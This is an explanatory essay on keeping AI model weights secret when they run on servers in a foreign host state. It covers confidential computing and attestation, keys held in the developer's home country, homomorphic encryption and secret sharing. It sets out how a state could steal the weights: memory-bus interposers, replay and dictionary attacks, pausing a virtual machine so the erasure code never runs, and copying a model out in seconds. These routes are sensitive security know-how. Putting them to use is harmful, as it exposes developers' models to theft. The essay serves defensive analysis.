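Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that customers would be able to run Gemini, Google's family of closed models, at their own sites. They would run it on Google Distributed Cloud, which Google manages and which ranges from one server to hundreds of racks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by August 2025 the product offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs.

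In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, from the lighter and cheaper line of Gemini models.

Some buyers are governments. SC Media listed three Singaporean agencies among the early adopters, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of the defense ministry. These agencies are in much the same position as a host state, because they control the site and answer to the government that polices it. There is no sign that Singapore has tried to extract the weights, but at least one leading developer now accepts that risk for some of its models.

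Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. According to Shirodkar, the US government has authorized it for Secret and Top Secret work. An air-gapped machine can't contact a key server in the developer's home country, so the key has to come from on-site equipment or be delivered by hand.

SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA, which sells the confidential computing technology, said in May 2026 that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems and that the technology would protect the weights. Dell's announcement confirms the plan for the models but doesn't mention confidential computing in connection with them.

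The Canadian developer Cohere uses the same technology for a different purpose. Its encrypted Model Vault, launched in September, protects customers' data from Cohere and from cloud providers (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's software checks the attestation before sending any data and refuses to connect if the vault is running unexpected code. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can inspect it. The product shows that remote attestation works as a commercial service, but not that Cohere would trust it to protect its weights in a customer's building.

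Protection for large systems is newer still, and a developer renting a fully protected rack abroad in 2026 would have been among the first. In April 2026, NVIDIA described a Google Cloud preview as the first confidential computing service in a public cloud to use Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. That October, the cloud company CoreWeave said it intended to extend the protection across the CPUs, GPUs and connecting links of its Rubin systems, starting with selected machines.

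### What the makers exclude

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what its design doesn't protect against, including bugs in the software that runs the model, a compromised key-release administrator, physical attack, and side channels such as the power use measured on route 7.

Intel also treats memory-bus interposer attacks as out of scope. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published such an attack on Intel's current server processors. In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the work "does not change" its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD, the other main maker of server CPUs, also excludes them. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude both these attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs in their academic design.

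When a maker calls an attack out of scope, it doesn't promise to stop the attack, and a customer who reports it shouldn't expect a fix, though the attack may still be hard to carry out. This may be a minor gap for a company renting servers in its own country. It matters more to a developer whose adversary holds the servers, because the gap includes the attacks that physical possession makes possible.

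The exclusion also conflicts with RAND's advice. RAND's report defines five security levels for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels and requires that the TEE include protection against physical attacks. A developer using a product whose maker excludes physical attacks can't meet that requirement without adding another barrier.

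### Why server chips gave up replay protection

Intel once sold processors with stronger memory protection. Encrypting memory can keep outsiders from reading the data, but a processor needs additional mechanisms to detect altered data. It needs still more to detect replay, in which an attacker records an encrypted value and puts it back after the program has changed it.

The first version of Intel's SGX, a TEE that appeared in 2015 on processors for ordinary computers, had all of this machinery. The processor kept a counter for every 64-byte line of protected memory and increased it with each write. The counter was an input to the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different encrypted bytes. It was also an input to a check value stored with the line, so an altered or outdated line failed the check. To stop an attacker from restoring an old counter too, the processor protected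 the counters with further counters, in a tree whose root never left the chip.

The tree needs more levels as the memory grows, and a read from memory can involve checking several of them. Suppose each entry covers eight entries below it. The early chips set aside 128 MB, which is about two million lines and requires seven levels. A terabyte, enough for the example model, is about 16 billion lines and requires twelve. The counters and check values also used about a quarter of the protected memory on the early chips.

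Server customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. In 2021, Intel brought out server processors that could protect up to 512 GB each, about 4,000 times as much as before. It achieved this by dropping the tree and encrypting each 16-byte block with only a fixed key and the block's address:

C = E(K, address, data)

This formula has no counter, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. AMD's server processors encrypt memory in a similar way.

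Someone who can watch the memory bus can exploit this without breaking the cipher. If a program stores a yes-or-no value in a block that otherwise never changes, only two encrypted values will appear at that address, and an observer who learns which is which can read the value from then on. Intel's response to the 2025 attack describes this technique, in which a passive device builds a dictionary for data that takes few values. An attacker who can also write to the bus can replace a block with an older copy, and the processor will decrypt it without raising an error.

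Cohere claims in its primer that memory dumps and cold-boot attacks (chilling and removing memory modules) "yield nothing useful", because data outside the processor is always encrypted. The claim is fair for a single snapshot but too optimistic for an observer who can watch the same addresses for days, as a host state could.

The dictionary method works poorly on the weights. A 16-byte block holds 16 one-byte weights and can take 2^128 different values, so an observer will rarely see a value they already know. Signing keys are more vulnerable to it, because software often handles them in small, predictable steps. An attacker who steals one can forge attestations (route 5).

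GPUs protect the weights differently. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the first with a confidential mode, leave their main memory unencrypted and rely on its location inside the processor's package, so there is no exposed memory bus on the circuit board to tap. An interposer is therefore mainly a threat to the CPU, which holds its own signing key and usually the key to the weights.

### When the guard works for the attacker

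The usual defense of the exclusion is that the building supplies the physical protection the chip lacks. A commercial data center has fences, guards, cameras and records of who opened which cabinet. An attacker would have to take a server out of service, open it, install an interposer and put the server back without a colleague noticing. The TEE, meanwhile, blocks administrators, who could otherwise access thousands of machines remotely.

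For most customers, this is a reasonable division of labor. A bank that rents GPUs from a cloud company in its own country worries about hackers and dishonest technicians. The cloud company, which employs the guards, shares this worry because it would lose customers after a theft.

A host state can order the guards to go home, or order the operator's technicians to fit the interposer and record the job as a repair. It may not need to enter the building, because imported servers pass through its customs and could be tampered with there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list tampering with hardware before it reaches the data center among the risks.

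Attestation wouldn't alert the developer to any of this. The signed report covers the firmware, the software and the chip's security settings, but not who is next to the rack or what they have attached to the circuit board. A server with a passive interposer can therefore send the same valid report as a server without one.

Attested hardware can therefore protect the weights from host software, but not from memory taps. If the chips and the approved software work as intended, a state that controls only the operating system and the network gets encrypted data, so that route can be closed in principle. A chip maker could probably close the memory route too by bringing back the counter tree for developers willing to accept major losses of speed and memory. On server processors without the counter tree, the developer depends on guards to prevent tapping, and the host can dismiss them.

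## The view that keys held abroad keep the developer in control

Attestation lets a developer decide which machines should get the key to its weights, but it doesn't determine where the key should be kept the rest of the time. Some people consider the key's location the more important choice. They argue that if the master copy of the key never leaves the developer's own country, the host state can't read the disks even if it seizes all of them, and the developer can shut down the site by refusing to send the key again.

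### Two layers of keys

The developer generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key:

stored file = E(K_data, weights)

wrapped key = E(K_master, K_data)

The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can both safely go to the foreign campus. The master key stays at home in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that uses the key internally and never outputs it. When a server abroad starts up, it sends the wrapped data key and its attestation report to the developer's key server. If the report passes, the HSM unwraps the data key and the key server releases it to that machine.

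The second layer adds convenience as well as safety. An HSM would take a long time to decrypt a terabyte, but it can unwrap 32 bytes almost instantly. The developer can also replace the master key by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of the whole file. To retire a model, the developer can erase the master key and its own copies of the data key, which makes every stored copy of the weights unreadable unless someone has kept the data key.

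Because the developer must release the keys again at each start, it can log every request, accept requests only at agreed times, or refuse them. It can also give each GPU's slice of the weights its own data key, so that a state that tricked the key server once would get only 14 GB of the example model. Separate keys add no protection inside a working rack, because all 72 slices must be decrypted at the same time.

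### Services that keep the key elsewhere

Large cloud companies already sell this arrangement for ordinary data. Google announced its External Key Manager in 2019, and Amazon followed with external key stores in 2022. The customer keeps a master key on equipment outside the cloud company's control, and the cloud has to contact that equipment whenever it needs to unwrap a data key. Amazon adds a layer of encryption with its own key, so neither Amazon nor the customer can unwrap the data key alone. Google can attach a reason to each request, such as routine use or a legal demand, and the customer can refuse requests based on that reason. However, the customer has to trust Google to give the true reason.

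In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE applied the idea to model weights by releasing the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for deciding when and where weights may be decrypted. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE is aiming at customers who want frontier models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that, unlike existing products that protect the customer's data, "WCM protects the model from the customer".

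Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a document that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the software builds that may open them. The developer and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it. The key server also needs an advance record of which manifest is genuine. Otherwise, the host could write a manifest approving its own software, sign it with its own keys, and present it as valid.

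To demonstrate the rule, Siddique sent the key server two requests. The server released the key for the first, which reported an approved build, and refused the second, which reported a modified build whose measurement wasn't on the list. Both requests used invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and no protected hardware was involved. All 91 tests in the public test suite pass, but they also use invented certificate roots and skip the check of GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The standard is still a preview, and the public evidence so far shows that its rules are consistent, but not that they would stop a state from getting around them.

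Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced early availability of a competing service in March 2026. The model's owner keeps the keys and releases them to other people's GPUs after those GPUs pass attestation. The company calls this protection "a certainty", but it depends on TEEs whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Corvex also wrongly describes the main memory of Hopper GPUs as hardware-encrypted.

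### What a raid would yield

The case for foreign-held keys is strongest when the machines are off. Suppose the host state raids the campus and the power fails during the raid. The state now has encrypted copies of every model the developer ever stored there, including the backups. Once the contents of memory have faded, the only key left in the building is the wrapped data key, which can't be used without the master key held in another country. For the same reason, the state can't read a drive that it intercepts at customs or pulls from a discarded server.

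Stealing disks and switched-off servers (Route 1) therefore does not expose the weights, even if the chips' defenses can be broken, provided that no machine has saved the data key to permanent storage.

The encrypted files also have to stay secure for as long as the weights are valuable. A large quantum computer would not do much against the 256-bit encryption on the weights, since the best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps. The exchange that delivers the data key is weaker, because many such exchanges use mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. A state that recorded one of these exchanges could recover the data key years later and decrypt its archived copy of the weights. Corvex uses ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. A developer should want this for any key that crosses the host's network.

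Cutting off a site is also much easier than guarding one. A developer that suspects a problem can stop releasing keys from its home country, and the host can't prevent this by revoking visas or expelling guards. Any server that restarts after that can't decrypt the weights. The host also loses access to future models, which may matter more to it than the one it has.

The log of key releases also makes covert work riskier. If the state moves a server to a laboratory and wants the weights in its memory, the server has to request the key. The developer might notice that the server received the key and then never answered a user. A careful state would avoid this by keeping the server in service while working on it.

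The arrangement makes the key server a single point of failure. If the key server or the connection to it fails, no server abroad can start.

### Apple's keys in Guiyang

All of this depends on keeping the key from the host. Apple's experience in China shows how a company can lose that protection while saying it still controls the keys.

After China's cybersecurity law took effect in 2017, Apple started storing Chinese customers' iCloud data, including emails, photos and locations, on servers in China that state employees handle. Fortune (2021) reported this from a New York Times investigation published that May. According to another Fortune (2021) article, Apple had planned to build and run the data center with an entity co-founded by the province of Guizhou.

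Apple originally kept the encryption keys in the United States, so Chinese authorities who wanted a customer's data had to go through the American legal system. Apple moved the keys for Chinese accounts to China in 2018. The Times reported that Apple stored the keys in the same data centers as the data they protected, and that security experts thought this made it nearly impossible for Apple to keep the government out. It found no proof that the government had looked at the data. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users' data and that it still controlled the keys.

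Apple's reply and the experts' concern are compatible. Apple may have been the only party able to send commands to the devices that held its keys, while the Chinese government could seize those devices at any time. In a case like this, where a key is kept matters more than which company administers it.

Keeping the keys in the United States would have protected much of iCloud's contents quite well, because a server can store a photo or a backup without reading it. But a server has to read an AI model's weights to run the model.

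The same mistake is easy to make with model weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a workflow in which the model's developer uploads its keys and release rules to a key store on the customer's premises. This is sensible for a hospital or a bank, whose servers can then restart when the internet connection is down. On a campus abroad, it would put the encrypted weights and the keys to decrypt them in the same building, as in Guiyang. The state would still have to break the key store or trick it into releasing the keys, but it would have no deadline. A WCM custodian inside the host country would create the same problem, so a developer needs to know where the key server is before relying on attested key release.

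### A terabyte in 16 seconds

The master key, however well guarded, stops protecting the weights once the data key reaches the rack. The decrypted weights are then in the host's building, and only the protections inside the chips keep the state from obtaining them.

The state might find a way past that shielding, perhaps through a flaw in software that the developer has approved. Siddique notes that if the approved program can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation. Help Net Security points out that WCM's checks also can't detect a report signed with a stolen chip key (route 5).

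The copying itself then takes very little time. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, a common link between a server and its GPU, carries up to about 64 GB per second in each direction:

1,000 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 16 seconds

Some designs use a lease to limit the damage. Under WCM, the software serving the model must renew its authorization at set intervals or else stop serving and wipe the key. But with a ten-minute lease, the state could copy the example model 38 times before the first renewal was due.

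Shorter leases don't solve this. If each of the 72 GPUs sent its 14 GB slice over a separate link of this speed, the whole model would be copied out in 0.22 seconds. A signal in optical fiber takes at least 0.11 seconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Washington and back. A lease short enough to interrupt the copying would leave almost no margin for ordinary network delays, so the service would keep shutting down.

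A covert host doesn't need to be fast. Moving one terabyte over 30 days takes less than 400 KB per second. The lease would renew throughout the month, because the machine would keep passing every check.

Leases are more useful when the state seizes a running rack openly and needs days to break into the chips. The developer refuses the next renewal, and the software erases its secrets before the state gets to them. For this to work, the software has to erase the weights as well as the key, since a machine that has already decrypted the weights no longer needs the key. It also has to actually remove them from memory, and Siddique warns that a program can record its state as "lapsed" without proving that it has removed anything.

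The host can simply stop the erasure software from running. A TEE prevents the host from reading a protected virtual machine, but the host still decides when that virtual machine gets processor time. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the platform operator controls availability, including the power, the network and whether the virtual machine starts at all. If the state pauses the virtual machine a minute before the lease expires, the erasure code never runs, and the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the power is on. The chip still protects them, so the pause doesn't give the state access to the weights, but it does give the state time to work on the hardware. Preventing this would require a timer inside the GPU that erases memory without relying on any software the host can pause.

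Frequent renewals also conflict with the advice from Pattern Labs and Anthropic to keep the key server offline except when a machine has to load weights. A developer could avoid this conflict by keeping a separate server online to sign short renewal messages and connecting the HSM with the master key only when a machine starts. Someone who broke into the renewal server could then extend a lease but couldn't obtain a key.

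### What revocation can still do

The developer revokes access by refusing to release the key again, so revocation takes effect only when a machine next needs the key. Ordinary encrypted disks on Amazon's cloud work the same way. If a customer disables a disk's master key, a virtual server already using the disk can keep reading it, because the hardware has the data key in memory. Disabling the master key blocks access only once the server detaches the disk and someone tries to attach it again.

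Revocation cannot protect a copy of the weights that has already been taken off the servers. It also fails if the state has copied the 32-byte data key, since that key decrypts any encrypted copy of the same file, including one the state archived a year earlier. Replacing the master key doesn't help, because the state no longer needs anyone to unwrap the data key. The developer can encrypt the weights again under a new data key, but the state can still decrypt the old files with the old key.

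The developer can still protect its next model by encrypting it under a new data key and never releasing that key to the campus. The earlier theft would not let the state decrypt the new file. Control over the keys can therefore limit the loss to models the developer has already run there, as long as it learns of the theft before it sends another model.

### Where European regulators drew the line

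European privacy regulators considered much the same problem in 2020. That July, the European Union's highest court ruled that companies couldn't rely on contracts alone when they sent personal data to countries whose authorities had excessive powers to obtain it. The host state in that case was the United States. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, responded with its *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools*.

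Use Case 1 in the recommendations is storage abroad, such as a backup, where nobody in the foreign country needs to read the data. According to the draft text quoted in *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01.2020* (2020), the board considered encryption effective here if the keys stayed solely with the company exporting the data or with trusted entities in Europe or in a country with adequate legal protection. The encryption also had to withstand the host government's code-breaking resources.

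In the European Data Protection Board's recommendations, Use Case 6 covers cloud providers that need unencrypted data, and Use Case 7 covers remote access for business purposes. Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data* calls the board's position on these two cases strict. Where the foreign authorities' powers went too far, the board could not envision any technical measure that would protect data a provider had to process unencrypted. It also thought contracts and internal policies would usually not be enough by themselves.

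DataGuidance's *EDPB adopts final version of recommendations on supplementary measures* (2021) reported that the board adopted a revised, final version on June 18, 2021. The three use cases kept their numbers, and the conclusions about storage and processing stayed the same. The main change let companies give more weight to how a government behaves in practice. The comparison published as EDPB (2021) shows that, under the final text, a company may go ahead without extra measures if it can document that it has no reason to expect the authorities to apply a problematic law to its data.

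A developer could reason the same way about a friendly host, but it would then rely on the host's intentions rather than on its own keys.

The board was interpreting privacy law with personal data in mind, not model weights. None of its seven use cases covers TEEs, although at least one respondent to the consultation asked for one that did, so Use Case 6 does not show that attested chips fail. It does support the narrower point that keys held abroad protect stored data only until a machine in the host country has to read it. The board left room for future technology that would let a provider work without access to unencrypted data. For an AI model, this would mean running it on servers that never decrypt the weights.

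## The view that the weights need never be decrypted

Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, which contradicts the possession argument's assumption that a machine must hold a secret in readable form to use it. If a rack could run a model with its weights encrypted throughout, the host state could tap every memory bus, open every chip and forge every attestation report, and it would still collect only encrypted data. The developer wouldn't have to trust the guards, the building's operator or the chip makers. The mathematics is sound, but the computations are extremely slow.

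### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation, took until 2009, when Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, described the first plausible scheme. FHE relies on two identities:

Enc(a) + Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Enc(a) · Enc(b) = Enc(a · b)

Here "equals" means that both sides decrypt to the same number. A model's layers are mostly additions and multiplications, so a server could in principle compute them without the key.

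A toy version of a 2010 scheme by van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan shows how. In it, the secret key is 1,001 and the messages are single digits. To encrypt a digit, the developer adds a random multiple of 10, called the noise, and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the developer divides the result by 1,001, takes the remainder and keeps its last digit.

3 → 3 + 20 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,080

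2 → 2 + 10 + 83 × 1,001 = 83,095

If the server adds these ciphertexts, it gets 140,175. Dividing by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 35, and the last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2. If it multiplies them, the remainder is 23 × 12 = 276, and the last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2. The server never needed the key. (Anyone could guess a key this small, but real keys are much larger.)

The noise grows with each multiplication. Suppose the server multiplies the result by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 11. The answer should still be 6. But 276 × 11 = 3,036, which is more than 1,001, so the remainder wraps around to 33 and the developer decrypts a 3.

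Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. Decryption is a series of additions and multiplications, so the server can carry it out under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number that can undergo more multiplications.

Most FHE systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and tolerates small errors in the results. With the settings used in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a ciphertext allows at most 13 multiplications in a row before it needs bootstrapping, which is itself 15 multiplications deep. On a GPU, bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that the system needed for one layer of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

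### Why softmax is expensive

Some steps in a language model aren't additions or multiplications. One is softmax, which converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

FHE schemes like CKKS cannot directly compute an exponential or a division, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is a good approximation of e^x near zero. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Covering a wider range of inputs therefore requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because they produce a few values far larger than the rest.

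Well-chosen approximations do little harm by themselves. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the non-linear steps of Llama-3-8B with polynomials and ran the modified model unencrypted on a small sample of text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79.

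Time is the bigger problem. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that non-linear steps took over 70% of the time Cachemir needed to generate a token. One reciprocal step (computing 1/x) took 45.5 seconds on a server CPU with the usual CKKS method. They cut this to 4.8 seconds by converting the number to a second FHE scheme, in which the server can look up the result in a table without seeing which entry it uses.

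### Hiding the weights instead of the prompt

Most of this research protects the customer's prompt from a server that already has the model. In *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the customer encrypts a query, the server runs GPT-2 on it, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. Fan and colleagues explicitly leave the server's weights unprotected. Yu, Ding and colleagues treat the weights as confidential, but their design hides them from the customer, while the server holds them unencrypted.

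A developer hosting abroad needs the opposite arrangement, in which it encrypts the weights at home and the server in the host country computes with them. A public prompt makes only the first layer easier. There the server multiplies plain numbers by encrypted weights, but the results are encrypted, so in every later layer it has to multiply ciphertext by ciphertext. When the weights are public and the prompt is secret, the server avoids most of this work. According to *AEGIS* (2026), it then multiplies ciphertexts only by plain numbers in the linear layers, and multiplies ciphertexts together only for attention (the step that relates each word to earlier ones) and activation functions.

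Products of two ciphertexts are more expensive because of how CKKS stores data. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), and the holder of the key s recovers the message, apart from a little noise, as b + a·s. Multiplying it by a plain number just multiplies both halves. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives:

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two. The server has to turn it back into a pair, a step called relinearization that requires extra key material from the developer. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the overhead as substantially higher than for other operations.

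Computation with encrypted weights works on a small scale. In *Felid* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, the server multiplies an encrypted weight matrix by encrypted vectors in the classification head, a small part at the end of the model. Doing this for a whole language model would be a far larger job.

Encrypted weights also take up much more memory. With Cachemir's settings, a ciphertext that allows one more multiplication holds 32,768 numbers and consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 94 bits. That comes to 47 bytes per weight, or 47 TB for the example model of a trillion weights. The GPUs in the example rack have about 21 TB of memory, so the developer would need three racks just to hold the model.

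The answers come out encrypted too. A language model generates one token at a time and needs each token to compute the next. For every token, the server would send an encrypted result to the developer, who would decrypt it, choose the token and send that back. The developer has to do this outside the host's territory, because the same key decrypts the weights. Each round trip takes perhaps a tenth of a second.

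### How fast the newest systems are

The newest systems run models with seven or eight billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the example model's trillion. Some papers time only the first phase, in which the server processes the whole prompt at once. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the fastest of these results on H100 GPUs. Others time the second phase, in which the server generates the answer token by token. These include Cachemir, ROSETTA and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026).

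| Source | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 366 s for a 128-token prompt |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 94.5 s for a 128-token prompt |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | eight H100s | 25.3 s for a 128-token prompt |
| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 1.6 min per output token |
| Yu, Ding and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 min per output token |
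| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | eight RTX 4090s | 33 s per output token |

In all of these systems the server has the weights unencrypted, so none of the times includes the extra work of encrypting them.

The Cachemir figure is doubtful. Yu, Ding and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote Cachemir, reimplemented it and got 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token on the same type of GPU. Both teams also estimated their totals by adding up the times of separate steps.

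Park and colleagues processed up to 4,096 input tokens but encrypted only the last 128, so the server handled the rest at ordinary speed. A developer who encrypted the weights couldn't use this shortcut, because anything computed from encrypted weights is also encrypted. Park and colleagues later reported a much faster time in conference slides, one second between tokens on eight RTX 5090 GPUs.

### From 17 minutes to 10 seconds per token

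Suppose the example rack gives a user 100 tokens per second without encryption. If FHE makes it 100,000 times slower, one token takes:

100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

An answer of 300 tokens would take three and a half days.

The published times give an estimate of the slowdown for smaller models. To generate a token for one user, a GPU normally has to read all the model's weights from its memory. Llama-3-8B takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and an A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so generating a token without encryption takes at least 8 milliseconds. ROSETTA's best time of 5.2 minutes is about 40,000 times as long. At that ratio, the example rack would need 400 seconds per token. The same estimate for the RTX 5090 slides gives a slowdown of about 1,000 times, which would mean 10 seconds per token on the rack.

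These estimates are probably too favorable to FHE. They leave out the encryption of the weights, and they assume that an ordinary GPU serves one user at a time, when it can serve many at once with little loss of speed. Many of the largest models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi-K2, for example, uses about 32 billion of its trillion. If the weights were encrypted, the server couldn't tell which ones to use, so it would have to compute with all of them, about 30 times as many for Kimi-K2, or ask the developer at every layer.

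FHE closes the state's routes to the weights inside the machine, but a slowdown of this size uses up nearly all the computing power that a developer gains by building abroad. If FHE is 40,000 times slower, a campus of 500,000 GPUs does as much useful work as 12 or 13 GPUs at home without FHE. Even at the slides' ratio of 1,000, the campus would be equivalent to only 500 GPUs, which fit in seven racks. The developer would do better to run those seven racks in its own country.

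Supporters can point out that FHE is improving fast. According to Park and colleagues, the best 2025 system took 295 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. A November 2026 system by You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds, about a twelfth as long. If FHE kept improving twelvefold each year, a slowdown of 40,000 would fall to about 23 in three years. Researchers are also designing chips specifically for FHE.

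But software gains usually get harder to find once engineers have made the obvious improvements. Adding GPUs also has limited benefit. The system from You et al. ran less than four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, partly because many of the bootstrapping steps must run one after another.

### Splitting each weight between two countries

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) hides the weights by dividing them among several servers. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret into shares, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1987 that parties holding such shares can jointly compute any function of the secret.

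For each weight W, the developer picks a random number R between 0 and q − 1. It sends one share, R, to a server in one country and the other share, W − R modulo q, to a server in another. Suppose W is 5, q is 101 and R is 37. The second share is 5 − 37 = −32, which is 69 modulo 101. Whatever the weight is, each share by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A state that seizes one server therefore learns nothing about the weights from the shares on it, even with unlimited computing power.

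To multiply the weight by a public input of 4, each server multiplies its own share:

37 × 4 = 148 ≡ 47 (mod 101)

69 × 4 = 276 ≡ 74 (mod 101)

47 + 74 = 121 ≡ 20 (mod 101)

The sum is 20, which is 5 × 4, and the servers didn't have to communicate until the end.

A real model has many layers, though, and the servers can't reveal the results in between. If a layer has 7,000 inputs, then 7,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to solve for all its weights with ordinary linear algebra. The servers therefore have to split the intermediate results as well, and multiplying two split numbers takes communication. In a common method, the servers start with shares of random numbers a and b and their product c. They reveal only x − a and W − b, which look random, and use the identity:

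W·x = c + (x − a)·b + (W − b)·a + (x − a)·(W − b)

Non-linear steps such as softmax take several exchanges of messages. If a model has 100 layers, each layer needs 10 rounds, and a round between distant countries takes 0.1 seconds, then communication alone takes:

100 × 10 × 0.1 = 100 seconds per token

PUMA, an MPC system with three servers, took about five minutes per token with the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B in 2023.

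The developer could shorten the delay by moving the servers closer together. Between two countries 300 km apart, a round trip takes a signal only about 3 milliseconds, so 1,000 rounds would take three seconds. But neighboring governments might also find it easier to cooperate, and MPC fails completely if they do, because they could copy their shares and add them together to recover every weight. The developer might never find out. One state could also steal the other's shares by hacking its server.

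Putting the second server in the developer's own country would prevent this, but each share is as large as the whole model, and the home server has to do about as much work as the one abroad. The developer would then need at least as many GPUs at home as it would need to run the unencrypted model there.

### Keeping a few layers at home

Split inference is a faster compromise that runs most of the layers unencrypted abroad and keeps a few at home. If each layer passes 7,000 two-byte numbers to the next, each transfer sends only 14 KB across the border. If each token needs one round trip of 0.1 seconds, a user could get up to 10 tokens per second.

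The protection is weak, however. If the developer keeps 5 of 100 equal layers at home, the host state can steal the other 95% of the weights. It can also see the numbers that its servers send to the missing layers and receive back. If the missing layers are in the middle of the model, these numbers are the examples it needs to train replacements. If they are at the beginning and end, the state can buy access as an ordinary customer and match its prompts and the answers it receives with the numbers passing through the servers. Training five layers this way should be much easier than training a whole model.

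Keeping more layers at home would make them harder to replace, but it would require more electricity and GPUs, which the developer lacks there. Researchers would have to test how many layers are enough, and the number might be too high for split inference to be useful.

The developer could also combine this approach with FHE by leaving the encrypted linear layers abroad and running the non-linear steps at home. Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8* divides the work in a related way for fine-tuning, though to protect the customer's data. The server runs the linear layers under encryption, and the customer's computer updates the fine-tuning weights. Splitting a model hosted abroad this way would avoid the polynomial approximations and most of the bootstrapping, but the linear layers would still require FHE. A Llama layer also has four non-linear steps, so a model with 100 similar layers would need 400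 round trips per token, which would take 40 seconds.

### Obfuscation

With FHE, the developer has to decrypt every answer. Program obfuscation would remove this step by turning a program into one that behaves the same but whose code reveals nothing useful. A server abroad could then take an unencrypted prompt and return an unencrypted answer without exposing the weights.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined ideal obfuscation in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). Under their definition, someone with the obfuscated code can efficiently learn nothing more than they could by just running the program and looking at its outputs. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

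The proof uses two programs designed to leak a secret. Program C contains two long random numbers, α and β. It returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program, runs it on α, and reveals the secret if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly never guess α, so they will see only zeros. But anyone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D and get the secret.

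The result rules out a perfect obfuscator that works on every program, but it doesn't show that a language model can't be obfuscated.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied mathematical assumptions in 2020. A model obfuscated this way reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behavior would. But if all such programs revealed the weights, the obfuscated one would too. The known constructions are also far too slow for a neural network of useful size.

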